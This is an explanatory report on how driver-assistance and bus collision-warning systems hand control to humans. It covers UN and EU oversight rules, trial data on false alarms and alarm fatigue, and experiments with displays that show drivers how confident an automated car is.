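| 5 seconds | Asks the driver to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeats the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 seconds | Tells the driver to take control at once | 361 m |
| 18 seconds | Starts to bring the car to a safe stop | 500 m |

Manufacturers may act sooner or skip stages. The limits are looser when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The system can wait five seconds before its first request, or ten if it confirms that the driver's eyes are on the road. That request may be purely visual, and the system can wait another ten seconds before adding sound or vibration. The driver in the Changan crash had let go of the wheel for about 13 seconds. The UN rules did not cover that car, but even under these limits the driver might have received only a symbol on the dashboard.

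These requests differ from low-confidence warnings because they depend on the driver's behaviour, and they would come at the same moment on a clear day and in thick fog. They help indirectly, because a driver who is already watching the road needs less time to respond when the system reaches one of its limits. But UNECE notes that monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

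### How the rules have changed since 2024

Since UN Regulation No. 171 came into force in September 2024, amendments have let the car do more by itself. The first series introduced provisions for manoeuvres that the system initiates and for driving without requests to put hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). Governments adopted a second series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Approvals under the older versions remain in use for now, so two new cars on the same road may have to meet different requirements.

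In May 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles sent forward changes to both the original version and the first series, for a vote in November. One of them, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would change the paragraph on boundaries to require the system to leave active mode when it detects that it has crossed a boundary, except while responding to an unavailable driver. The exception makes sense, since a car that is stopping because its driver has collapsed should finish stopping even if it enters fog.

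The same proposal would extend hands-off driving, at up to 130 km/h, to roads that resemble motorways. The car would first have to check the road's characteristics over at least 500 metres or 30 seconds. It would also have to ask the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least seven seconds before the suitable stretch ends, which is about 250 metres at 130 km/h. A fixed lead time is possible here because a map usually shows where a road changes. For a bank of fog, a low sun or a pedestrian the camera can barely make out, the requirement is still an "appropriate" lead time, and a car can't guarantee seven seconds' notice of something it hasn't yet detected.

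Level 3 cars come under UN Regulation 157, which does give the person in the driver's seat a period of ten seconds to respond.

### Sensors that protect people near machines

Machinery standards, by contrast, require a guard on an industrial robot or a driverless factory truck to make the machine safe before a person comes to harm, whatever that person does. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a technical specification for sensors used this way, IEC TS 62998, in 2019, and is now turning it into a full international standard. National committees voted on the IEC's draft, *Safety of machinery* (2026), until 1 May 2026, and publication is planned for September 2027.

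The draft covers sensors that detect people or parts of their bodies, and sensors that have to tell people apart from other objects. In public places, detection may include a person's wheelchair, walking stick or drip stand. An annex gives children's body sizes, which matters because older standards for protective sensors have focused on adults indoors.

Here a sensor must send the machine's control system confidence information along with each decision, such as "person in the zone", or measurement, such as a distance. This information indicates how far the control system can rely on that output. Suppose a laser scanner in a clean hall reports a person at 2.4 metres, give or take 0.1. Dust then makes the beam noisier, and the scanner reports 2.4 metres, give or take 0.5. The control system now has to allow for the person being as close as 1.9 metres, so it slows the machine.

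The draft treats this separately from faults. A sensor fault triggers a fault reaction, typically a stop. A sensor that still works but makes larger errors because of its surroundings keeps reporting and changes its confidence information. This is more useful than a single alarm because the machine can slow down when confidence drops moderately, rather than stopping every time there is some dust in the air.

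The draft also sets minimum probabilities for this information. For a measurement, this is a coverage probability, the chance that the true value lies within the stated range, and for a yes-or-no output it is a decision probability. The minimum applies at a high demand rate, meaning that people often come near the machine. The demand rate matters because the same hourly failure limit allows a larger share of entries to be missed when entries are rarer. For example, a hypothetical sensor that may fail dangerously no more than once in a million hours may miss one entry in ten million if someone enters the zone ten times an hour, but about one in 40,000 if someone enters once a day.

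This is the closest any of these texts comes to a confidence threshold, but it is not a threshold on a detector's raw score. The maker of a neural network would first have to show that the network's scores are well calibrated under the environmental conditions where the sensor will work. IEC also has the sensor report its confidence to a control system, which can act in a fraction of a second, rather than to a worker, who might be looking the other way.

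### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and decide to disregard or reverse that output. They must also have a stop button or similar means of bringing the system to a halt in a safe state.

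Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. That is a modest demand, because someone who knows about the tendency may still give in to it after a hundred correct warnings. UN Regulation 171 goes further by requiring the car to check where the driver is looking and to act if the driver doesn't respond.

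The article sets no confidence threshold. Article 15 requires providers to state the system's accuracy, and the measure they used, in the instructions for use. This could help an overseer decide when to distrust the system, but an average accuracy doesn't show which detections are doubtful.

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, don't apply directly to cars, because vehicles already have their own approval laws. Instead, the European Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Car makers will therefore meet the principle of human oversight mainly through rules such as UN Regulation 171.

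The 2024 text puts machinery in a different group, and Article 14 can apply directly to an AI safety component in a machine that needs an outside assessment. The text set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

### Responsibility and control

Critics of these rules object that naming a human as the safeguard settles who is to blame but does little to prevent crashes. The European Transport Safety Council made this case against the latest UN amendments, pointing out that the driver remains fully legally responsible while the car does more of the driving, and must step in within a split second when it fails. Norway also raised doubts, telling the working party in January 2026 that hands-off driving and manoeuvres begun by the system may bring driver assistance too close to automated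 driving.

UNECE requires controllability, which it defines as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided when a hazardous condition occurs. Under paragraph 5.3.6, the driver must be able to manage whatever the system does with the controls, including when it fails, reaches a boundary or switches off. The design must allow for the driver's likely reaction time in the situation. Manufacturers can, for example, limit how hard the system steers, adjust the car's position in the lane, or monitor the driver.

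This answers part of the objection, because it puts duties on the manufacturer that the driver's legal responsibility doesn't remove. Suppose the system mistakes a tar seam for a lane marking and steers towards the next lane. If it steers gently and the driver can overpower it with 50 newtons of force, an attentive driver has time to correct it. An approval authority can test both on a track and refuse to approve a system that jerks the wheel.

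Human override works less well when the system does nothing. A car travelling at 50 km/h that normally brakes for pedestrians at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared starts braking 32 metres away. If it misses a pedestrian, a driver who takes the absence of braking as the first sign of trouble and needs 1.5 seconds to react has 11 metres left. Stopping in that distance takes about 8.5 metres per second squared, close to the most a car can achieve on a dry road. If the driver hesitates for another half second, the car can't stop in time. To be safe, the driver has to brake before the system normally would, as though it weren't there.

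The regulation requires the authority to check some situations that are critical for the driver's control at a boundary, such as an object that is difficult to detect. But it doesn't specify how much reaction time to allow, and a tester on a track, unlike a driver on the way home from work, knows that something is about to happen.

One rule limits the scope for shifting blame. A manufacturer must report a crash that sets off an airbag or injures someone badly enough to need medical help if the system was on or in stand-by at the time or within the previous five seconds. If a system reaches a boundary and hands over control two seconds before such a crash, the manufacturer must still report the crash and investigate whether the system contributed.

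There is little public evidence on whether drivers make up for the gaps. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China asked in January 2026 whether there was evidence that earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and that Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments added new uses and weren't meant to repair safety defects. The chair of the working party said the group would welcome safety data from any delegation.

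At least once a year, manufacturers must report how often the system switched itself off because it had crossed a boundary and how often the car had to respond to an unavailable driver. They don't have to report how many drivers took over in time after a boundary warning, so an authority can't tell from these reports how often the warnings worked.

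## Pedestrian warnings on city buses and the problem of false alarms

City buses offer some of the best public evidence on whether drivers act on warnings. Professional drivers run fixed routes with many pedestrians, and the equipment can log the time and place of every warning. In several American trials, researchers hid the warnings from drivers on some buses, or for the first few months, and compared those logs with logs recorded when drivers could see and hear them.

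Most of these trials used Shield+, a camera system from the bus equipment supplier Rosco and Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver assistance cameras. Shield+ warns that a person may be in danger, not that perception is poor, so its alerts aren't low-confidence warnings in the strict sense. But with both kinds of warning, the driver has to keep reacting after hundreds that proved unnecessary.

### How Shield+ times a warning

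Shield+ has four cameras. One faces ahead from the middle of the windscreen, another covers the blind spot behind the left windscreen pillar, and two face forwards from near the back of the bus, one on each side. For each pedestrian or cyclist, the software estimates the time to collision, which is how long the bus and the person would take to meet on their current paths. *Active Safety-Collision Warning Pilot in Washington State* (Spears, Lutin and colleagues, 2017) gives the two time limits that trigger warnings. At 2.5 seconds or less, one of three displays around the windscreen shows a yellow light, without sound. At one second or less, the display flashes red and an alarm sounds. The position of the lit display shows the driver which side to look at.

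At 20 km/h a bus covers 14 metres in 2.5 seconds and less than 6 metres in one. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and notices nothing until the red alarm will therefore reach the person before starting to brake. The yellow light comes early enough, but it helps only if the driver sees it.

Distance alone would be a useless trigger in a city, where people walk within two metres of a bus all day. A trigger based on time to collision excludes most of these people, because someone walking alongside a bus isn't getting closer to its path. *Collision Avoidance System for Buses*, a paper by the system's makers (Englander, Cacic and colleagues), describes software that ignores people moving away from the bus or parallel to it and warns about those moving towards it. Someone on the pavement should set off the red alarm only if they suddenly change direction. A cyclist who pulls up beside a bus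 at a junction should appear on the display but not set off an alarm unless the driver begins to turn.

Bus stops are much harder. The driver steers towards the kerb at an angle of up to 45 degrees, then straightens out. For a moment the bus is heading for the people waiting. The software uses only the current path, so the estimated time to collision drops sharply and the alarm sounds, even though the driver intends to straighten out. Switching the alarm off near stops would be a poor solution, because people waiting for a bus or leaving one accounted for 10.8% of deaths and 22.3% of injuries in US bus crashes from 2008 to 2015, according to federal figures cited by Englander and colleagues.

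Pedestrian warnings also work only in daylight. Drivers in several trials complained about this, since they have the most trouble seeing people at night.

### Warnings with the displays on and off

In the Washington State trial, 38 buses at eight transit agencies covered 352,129 miles from April to June 2016. On the buses with working displays, Shield+ gave 721 yellow lights and 17 red pedestrian alarms per 1,000 miles. At the fleet's average speed of about 15 mph, that is 11 yellow lights an hour and one red alarm every four hours. Warnings about vehicles ahead were more than five times as common as red pedestrian alarms. Drivers also complained that the beeps mixed with those of the fare box and the stop-request button.

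Spokane's transit agency kept its systems silent because it worried about how its drivers would react. The two buses that supplied data logged 1,394 yellow lights and 28 red alarms per 1,000 miles. Spears and colleagues combine the two kinds of warning and report that the live buses had 43% fewer. They attribute this to drivers learning to avoid the situations that cause warnings. That may be so, but the comparison is between two buses in one city and about thirty in others, and Spokane's routes may simply have busier pavements.

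Goodall and Ohlms (2022), in *Evaluation of a Transit Bus Collision Avoidance Warning System in Virginia*, avoid this problem by comparing each agency with itself before and after it turned on the displays. The project put Shield+ on 51 buses at nine agencies, six of which produced enough data. The figures below are warnings per 100 kilometres, and those for red warnings include warnings about vehicles.

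| Agency | Red, silent | Red, live | Yellow, silent | Yellow, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacksburg | 27.0 | 21.0 | 201.3 | 180.9 |
| Harrisonburg | 34.3 | 36.6 | 319.4 | 289.6 |
| Lynchburg | 11.7 | 2.8 | 125.0 | 38.6 |
| Alexandria | 15.0 | 8.2 | 317.0 | 185.6 |
| Hampton Roads | 5.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
| Washington, D.C. region | 4.6 | 4.6 | 53.0 | 38.9 |

Yellow lights became less frequent at five of the six agencies, while red warnings fell at three, rose at two and stayed level at one. The largest drop, in Lynchburg, is based on only two buses. In Los Angeles, collision warnings from the rear side cameras fell by over 17% on the left and 39% on the right once drivers could see them, according to Metro Magazine's *LA Metro, Mobileye, Rosco Win Innovative Solutions Award for Multi-Camera System*.

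Fewer warnings might mean safer driving, or just that drivers have learned how to avoid triggering the system. The two overlap, since giving pedestrians more room achieves both. *Testing of a Vision-Based Pedestrian Collision Warning System on Transit Vehicles* (Hadi, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a Miami trial that looked at the driving itself. The trial compared five buses with live displays and five with silent ones, using video of what the drivers did when the system logged a warning. Drivers visibly reacted to 58% of pedestrian warnings on the live buses and 46% on the silent ones. They gave way to people who were crossing, or about to cross, 88% of the time on the live buses and 58% on the silent ones.

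The Miami figures are the most direct evidence from these trials that pedestrian warnings change what drivers do, but they aren't uniform. For the right rear camera, drivers reacted less often with live displays (68%) than with silent ones (85%). The live buses also got about as many pedestrian warnings per day as the silent buses (about 23 per bus, against 24), and more per mile. The researchers suggest that these warnings depend more on what pedestrians do than on what drivers do.

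### What drivers thought

Drivers mostly disliked the system. In Washington State, 37% of survey responses called Shield+ helpful and 63% called it distracting, and two thirds of drivers' answers were against driving with it full-time. At King County Metro in Seattle, 70% of responses were favourable, compared with 9% at Kitsap Transit. Opinions showed no clear trend over the three months. In Miami, 20 to 22% of 57 drivers were consistently positive and 50 to 55% were mostly negative.

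Virginia's 151 responses look more favorable, with 70% calling the system at least somewhat helpful, but 76% also called it at least somewhat distracting. Part of the difference comes from the questionnaires. Washington's drivers had to rate the system on a single scale from very helpful to very distracting, whereas Virginia's drivers answered separate questions about helpfulness and distraction, and many evidently thought it was both.

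The main complaint was false alarms, which 75% of the Virginia drivers noticed often or sometimes. One driver wrote that left-turn alarms were wrong so often that they had learned to ignore them, though they still checked for a pedestrian each time. Supervisors in Blacksburg saw what looked like attempts to cover the displays or remove their mountings.

### Too few collisions to count

No bus with Shield+ hit a pedestrian or cyclist during the Washington trial, while other buses at the seven agencies in the state's transit insurance pool hit nine. This proves very little, as Spears and colleagues acknowledge. Those agencies average one reportable collision of any kind every 812,335 miles. At that rate, buses covering 352,129 miles have about a 65% chance of no reportable collision even without a warning system.

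A trial would have to be far larger to settle the matter. By the usual statistical formula, an 80% chance of detecting a halving of collisions requires about 38 million miles with the system and 38 million without it, or roughly a thousand buses in each group for a year. Detecting a halving of collisions with pedestrians alone would take longer because they are even rarer.

Washington's researchers instead applied the fall in warnings to past insurance claims and estimated that Shield+ could cut collision claims by 58.5%. The estimate assumes that collisions fall in proportion to warnings, which nobody has shown. A later federal report cites the trial as indicating a potential 43% reduction in collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but the 43% is a difference in warnings.

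Goodall and Ohlms cite a more encouraging result from London, a reported 29% fall in collisions on 66 buses with Shield+. If London's buses had collisions at Washington's rate, the 66 buses would have about three a year, and chance could easily produce such a fall. London may well have counted much milder collisions, which would make the result less likely to be due to chance but less informative about injuries.

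Pierce Transit, in Tacoma, won a $1.66 million federal grant for a large follow-up that would have equipped all 176 of its 40-foot buses and run them for an estimated 4.4 million miles. It never took place because the agency and the warning system's vendor couldn't agree on a contract, according to the Federal Transit Administration's *Pierce Transit Automated Collision Avoidance and Mitigation Safety Research and Demonstration Project* (2022). Pierce Transit instead tested a different system on 30 buses. That system used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and could brake the bus by itself. The agency turned off both the braking and the driver warnings, partly because the bus manufacturer wasn't available to confirm that the retrofit was safe. As a result, the trial measured the detector's accuracy but not how drivers responded to warnings.

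### What counts as a false alarm

The Pierce Transit detector logged 1.2 warnings per operating hour, and 93.5% were false on the four buses where researchers checked the warnings against video. The Washington trial put Shield+'s false alarms at 3.2%. The figures differ partly because the researchers meant different things by "false".

| Trial and system | What made a warning false | Share false |
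|---|---|---|
| Washington State, Shield+ (Spears and colleagues) | No conflict with a person visible on video | 3.2% |
| Washington State, Shield+ (Englander and colleagues) | Nobody on a possible collision course | Under 1% |
| Miami, Shield+, first route (Hadi and colleagues) | No pedestrian in view | 28% |
| Miami, Shield+, second route (Hadi and colleagues) | No pedestrian in view | 13% |
| Pierce Transit, lidar (Federal Transit Administration) | No dangerous event in the recordings | 93.5% |

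The Federal Transit Administration counted nearly 60% of the false warnings at Pierce Transit as false because there was no strong braking force, and nearly 40% because the object was outside the bus's path. Under the braking standard, a warning about a real pedestrian would probably count as false if the driver was already slowing gently. Some objects posed no risk, such as snow on the bus's own bike rack.

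Differences in how the tests defined a false alarm don't fully explain their results. Miami's test used the most lenient definition, counting a warning as true if any pedestrian was in view, yet Shield+ did worse there than in Washington. Among the Washington agencies, its false alarm rate ranged from 1.0% at Pierce Transit to 6.8% at Ben Franklin Transit, where a stop sign with other objects around it set off pedestrian alarms on some buses. Installation and settings seem to matter a good deal.

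Englander and colleagues also classified 20.9% of a sample of 8,817 collision warnings as "subjective" alerts, in which a person was briefly on a collision course but an attentive driver would have seen no risk. The researchers sorted 1,314 of these alerts from the front camera by place, and 1,022 had happened at bus stops. Drivers who complain of false alarms probably mean these alerts, and better recognition of people will not remove them, because the person was there.

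Researchers on driver behaviour make the same distinction between false and unnecessary alarms. Nadler, Young and Fisher review the evidence in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, written for the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. A false alarm seems random to the driver, whereas an unnecessary alarm has a cause the driver can see, in a situation the driver judges safe or has already dealt with. In a 2007 driving experiment by Lees and Lee, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms trusted the system more, and slowed and braked more in a critical situation, than drivers who had received false ones.

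Surveys of car owners also suggest that drivers tolerate some unnecessary warnings. In a 2010 survey, 43% of drivers reported forward collision warnings when they saw no risk of a crash, but only 21% disliked such warnings. In a 2015 survey, the figures were 61% and 12%. These results may not apply to city bus drivers, who get several warnings an hour while working, whereas private owners get them only occasionally.

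### Why a good detector mostly gives false warnings

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false warnings if the danger is rare enough. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made this argument about collision warnings for drivers in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-Centred Collision-Warning Systems* (1997). It needs three numbers: the base rate *p*, the share of dangerous moments that the detector catches *d*, and the share of safe moments in which it warns anyway *f*. The share of warnings that are true is then

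true share = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the detector catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe moments. In a million moments:

- There are 100 dangers, and the detector warns about 99 of them.
- There are 999,900 safe moments, and it warns in 9,999 of them.
- Of its 10,098 warnings, 99 are true, which is just under 1%.

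The detector is right in 99% of all moments, but only about 1 in 100 of its warnings is for a real danger. Catching every danger would barely raise that share, because it would add one true warning to ten thousand others.

Half of the warnings would be true if there were 99 false ones to go with the 99 true ones. That would be a false alarm in about 0.01% of the 999,900 safe moments, a hundredth of the original rate. As a rule of thumb, half the warnings are true when the false-alarm rate is about equal to the base rate of the danger.

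Raising the threshold makes a larger share of the warnings true, but the detector also misses more dangers. If its scores follow the bell curves of standard signal detection theory, with the same spread for safe and dangerous moments, the threshold that makes half the warnings true cuts detection from 99% to about 81%. Reducing false alarms without missing so many dangers requires a better detector or more evidence per warning, such as several frames.

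Whether a Shield+ warning is true depends on what counts as danger. Most of the warnings are true if danger means a person on a possible collision course at that instant, which happens many times a day, but almost none are if it means a collision that would have happened without the warning. The engineers who call the system accurate and the drivers who call it useless could therefore both be right. At Washington's rates, the live buses would give around 14,000 red pedestrian alarms for every reportable collision of any kind. A driver who covers 25,000 miles a year would hear about 430 of these alarms annually and have a reportable collision about once in 32 years.

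### Do people stop responding?

In the laboratory, people's responses follow an alarm's reliability fairly closely. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted participants' demanding main task with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, while the rest tended to answer all of them or none.

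This matching is a bad strategy when lives are at stake, because someone who answers a quarter of the alarms without knowing which are true also misses three quarters of the real emergencies. It is understandable, though, when each response takes effort away from other work and most achieve nothing.

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies and found that people did worse with an aid that was less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. The 70% figure, often quoted as a design rule, doesn't translate directly to the road, because reliability in such experiments generally means the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, and the events to be detected are common. By that measure, the detector in the example above is 99% reliable, yet only one in a hundred of its warnings is true.

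Hospitals are an example of a safety-critical workplace with frequent alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, counted over 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from the monitors of 461 intensive-care patients. Most were silent, but the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms that the researchers checked, 89% were false. These counts measure the alarm load on nurses, but not how many real emergencies nurses ignored.

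The best-known contrary result comes from air traffic control. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 real-world alerts telling controllers that two aircraft might come too close, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they left more true alerts unanswered or responded more slowly. Controllers had often redirected the aircraft before the alert arrived.

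The controllers could check an alert against a screen showing the same aircraft, which makes it fairly safe to disregard a false one. A bus driver can likewise check an alert about a pedestrian in plain view ahead. For a cyclist in the blind spot by the rear door, the driver has only the display and perhaps a mirror, so a habit of ignoring alarms is much more dangerous there. I think this explains why the two bodies of evidence differ, but neither study tested it.

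The bus trials don't show drivers ignoring warnings altogether either. In Miami, drivers reacted to more warnings when the displays were live than when they were silent, despite a false-alarm rate of 13%. In Cleveland, where the Federal Transit Administration tested another warning system on 24 buses for six months, 9% of the pedestrian alerts that researchers analysed were false, and drivers braked more often and sooner. But both trials were short, and their false-alarm rates were far below the rates of 50% or more that caused problems in the laboratory. A Houston trial of collision warnings on five buses led to complaints of "beep fatigue".

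Too many false alarms can also make people overreact. Nadler and colleagues cite a 2004 simulator study in which frequent false alarms made drivers brake unnecessarily. On a bus, this can injure standing passengers, and the danger grows if the system itself brakes. In an earlier American trial, false alarms and jerky automatic braking led to slips and falls.

The same review describes a 2003 experiment by Bliss and Acton that conflicts with the usual advice. Drivers whose alarms were false half the time crashed less than drivers whose alarms were false 25% of the time or never. Nadler and colleagues suspect that drivers with an unreliable system watched the road themselves. If so, drivers with a nearly perfect warning system would be the least prepared for a pedestrian it misses.

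### Graded warnings

If a loud alarm set at the right threshold misses too many dangers, designers can add a quieter signal with a lower threshold. Shield+ bases its signals on time, with a yellow light at 2.5 seconds and a red alarm at one second. Signals can also be based on the strength of the evidence, as in a likelihood alarm, which shows how probable the danger is. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz used colour or synthetic speech to indicate that probability to people doing a tracking task and a monitoring task at once. They found that such displays can help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load.

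Suppose the warnings in the earlier example are graded, with a loud alarm at the higher threshold and a light at the original, lower one. Per million moments, the loud alarm sounds about 160 times and covers 81 of the 100 dangers. It is right about half the time, which is probably enough to keep a driver's trust. The light comes on alone about 9,900 times and covers another 18 dangers, which makes it right about once in 550 times. Drivers will learn to ignore the light, so in practice the system will catch 81% of dangers, not 99%.

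Some Miami drivers told interviewers that they were too busy to watch the displays and wanted earlier, audible warnings. Nadler and colleagues worry, by contrast, that drivers could pay too much attention to cautionary lights and be late to notice an imminent threat elsewhere. They also think frequent mild warnings help by teaching drivers what a warning looks like before they need one.

Rosco and Mobileye's software now recognises when a bus is pulling into a stop by its turn to the right, quick turn back and sharp slowing, and is less sensitive to pedestrians during the manoeuvre. Red alarms from the front camera fell from 51.8 to 27.1 per 1,000 miles at one agency and from 111.4 to 48.2 at another. In most cases a yellow light replaced the red alarm.

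The change clearly benefits drivers, but Englander and colleagues counted the alarms that disappeared without counting how many of them were about people in real danger, so the added risk to pedestrians is unknown. They extended the change to pedestrian crossings, and their illustration shows a person crossing in front of an approaching bus who triggered the red alarm before the change but only the silent light afterwards. An attentive driver would not need the alarm there, but a driver looking at a passenger would.

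### Earlier warnings and more false ones

Large, Harvey and colleagues studied the trade-off between how early a warning comes and how accurate it is in *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance*. Twenty-four drivers in a simulator drove along a high street where pedestrians approached the kerb and some stepped into the road. The system warned about all of these pedestrians. Earlier warnings were more often false because more of the pedestrians stayed on the kerb. The share of false warnings was 20% at two seconds before a possible collision, 40% at three seconds, 60% at four and 80% at five.

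Drivers trusted the three-second and four-second warnings most, even though about half of them were false. They trusted the two-second warnings least, although these were the most accurate. Earlier warnings also made drivers brake earlier and more gently. On average, cars stopped 18 metres short of the pedestrian after a five-second warning and 6.2 metres short after a two-second one. Some drivers seemed to disregard the five-second warnings and rely on their own judgement.

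All these false alarms were about a visible pedestrian who might well have crossed, so in Nadler and colleagues' terms most of them were unnecessary rather than false. The false-alarm rate also changed along with the warning time, so we can't tell how much trust was gained from the extra second and how much was lost to the extra false alarms. Each drive lasted only five minutes, and drivers who can tolerate five warnings in that time, three of them false, for an afternoon may find the same rate unbearable over a full shift.

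### Staying quiet when the driver is already braking

Many needless warnings arrive after the driver has started to respond. This is almost inevitable if the software calculates time to collision by assuming that the bus will hold its current speed. If a driver travelling at 20 km/h brakes smoothly, at 1.5 metres per second squared, to stop 2 metres short of someone on a crossing, the calculated time is 2.2 seconds when braking begins and falls to a minimum of 1.6 seconds. The yellow light would therefore stay on until the bus had almost stopped, even though the driver was responding correctly.

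A driver in Alexandria suggested silencing the forward collision alarm whenever the brake is on. That would be simple, but a driver who brakes for a bus stop may not have seen the cyclist coming up on the inside. A safer rule would silence the alarm only if the bus is already braking hard enough to avoid that particular person. In the example, the bus needs to brake at about 1.3 metres per second squared to stop just before the person, so braking at 1.5 would silence the alarm, and the alarm would return if the driver eased off.

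When in doubt, the system has to warn, because the software may have misjudged the distance or the person may speed up. Suppression can also go too far. Engineers had programmed the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 to delay hard braking for a second to guard against false alarms.

### What a false alarm costs

How many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more danger depends on what a false alarm does to the driver. Nadler and colleagues put this into a formula. The expected cost of a stretch of driving is the cost of hitting a pedestrian, multiplied by the sum of three terms:

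- the number of correct warnings times the chance of a strike after one
- the number of misses times the chance of a strike after one
- the number of false alarms times the chance of a strike after one

Their example uses invented numbers, with ten real threats in 100 miles and a cost of $2 million per strike. The chance of a strike is 0.1% after a correct warning, 10% after a miss and 1% after a false alarm. The last column below repeats the calculation with a 0.1% chance after a false alarm.

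| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost | Cost if false alarms do less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about warning | 2 | 2 | $456,000 | $420,000 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | $278,000 | $224,000 |
| Ready to warn | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 | $79,800 |

With the original numbers, the middle setting is best, and the system that warns most readily is barely better than the one that warns least. If a false alarm is one-tenth as harmful, the system that warns most readily is clearly best. The best threshold therefore depends on the chance that a false alarm leads to a strike, either by distracting the driver or by making the driver ignore a later warning. Nadler and colleagues point out that this chance may rise with each additional false alarm, so a manufacturer can't look up a fixed value for it. No bus trial has come close to measuring it, because a trial would need enough collisions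 to compare.

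## Experiments that show drivers how certain the car is

Shield+ shows a bus driver nothing until a person is within 2.5 seconds of the bus. For cars that steer and brake by themselves, researchers have tested a continuous display of how reliable the automation is at that moment. Drivers can pay less attention when the level is high, then look up and get ready when it drops, before any emergency. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators and videos.

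### Two experiments from 2013

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) had people use a highly automated car in a simulator while they worked on other tasks. When the automation was uncertain, one group saw a symbol of a confused cartoon face with its palms held out, and the other group saw no symbol. Everyone drove with a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When it failed, the drivers with the symbol kept a longer time to collision. They also seemed more aware of the traffic around them and knew better that the system could fail, yet they rated it as more trustworthy than the other group did.

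In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues simulated a drive in snow with 59 Swedish drivers. One group had seven bars in the instrument cluster showing how well the car could currently drive itself. These drivers took control faster when they needed to than the drivers without the bars, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less.

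Both displays helped drivers when the automation reached its limits, but one raised trust and the other lowered it. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) also point out this contrast in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) suspect that bars lower trust because they don't show what the car is unsure about. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Peintner and colleagues in which bars and percentages both reduced trust.

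Lower trust may also be the right result. A driver who believes the car can handle any snowstorm should trust it less after seeing the bars fall, and one who expects it to fail at every bend should trust it more after seeing it take bends safely. A change in the average trust rating is therefore a poor measure of whether a display worked.

### Trust that follows reliability

A confidence display should make the driver more careful when the car is more likely to fail. A hypothetical example shows how much this can help. A car passes 1,000 junctions. Its display shows high confidence at 900 of them, and the car makes a mistake at 9 of those. The display shows doubt at the other 100, and the car makes a mistake at 20 of those. Two drivers each watch closely at 180 junctions and catch every mistake the car makes there.

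| Where the driver watches | Caught when the display shows doubt (of 20) | Caught when it shows confidence (of 9) | Total caught (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% of all junctions, ignoring the display | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 90% of doubtful junctions, 10% of the rest | 18 | 0.9 | 18.9 |

The second driver catches more than three times as many mistakes with the same effort, though both drivers might well report the same level of trust in the car.

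The gain depends entirely on how well the scores identify mistakes. If the display showed doubt at random, the second driver would catch 5.2 mistakes, like the first. Even with good scores, the second driver catches fewer of the car's high-confidence mistakes than the first. These mistakes usually include any pedestrian the detector never drew a box around.

*Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, published in January 2026, tested the effect of bad scores. Twenty people in a simulator had to decide whether to take over from a car whose confidence display was only sometimes accurate. They made more correct decisions, and trusted the system more, when the displayed confidence matched the car's actual reliability. With 20 people, the size of the effect is very uncertain, but its direction matches what the arithmetic predicts. A carmaker would therefore have to calibrate the score for fog and night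 driving before showing it to drivers, who would rely on it most in those conditions.

Some researchers choose a display by how highly people rate it. Colley and colleagues showed 74 people a simulated driverless car with overlays on its windscreen. For some of them, software adjusted up to 16 settings, such as the transparency of the coloured areas, to improve their ratings of trust, perceived safety, mental effort and appearance. Ratings were better after three days if the software kept adjusting the design. But the procedure doesn't lower a design's score for making people trust the car more than they should. That did little harm in this study, because the passengers never had to take over. In a car that the driver must supervise, the same procedure could produce an attractive display that leads drivers to stop watching.

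### Marking the object in doubt

A single confidence level for the whole car signals that the driver should look up, but not where to look. Several recent experiments instead use the windscreen or a screen to show what the car perceives.

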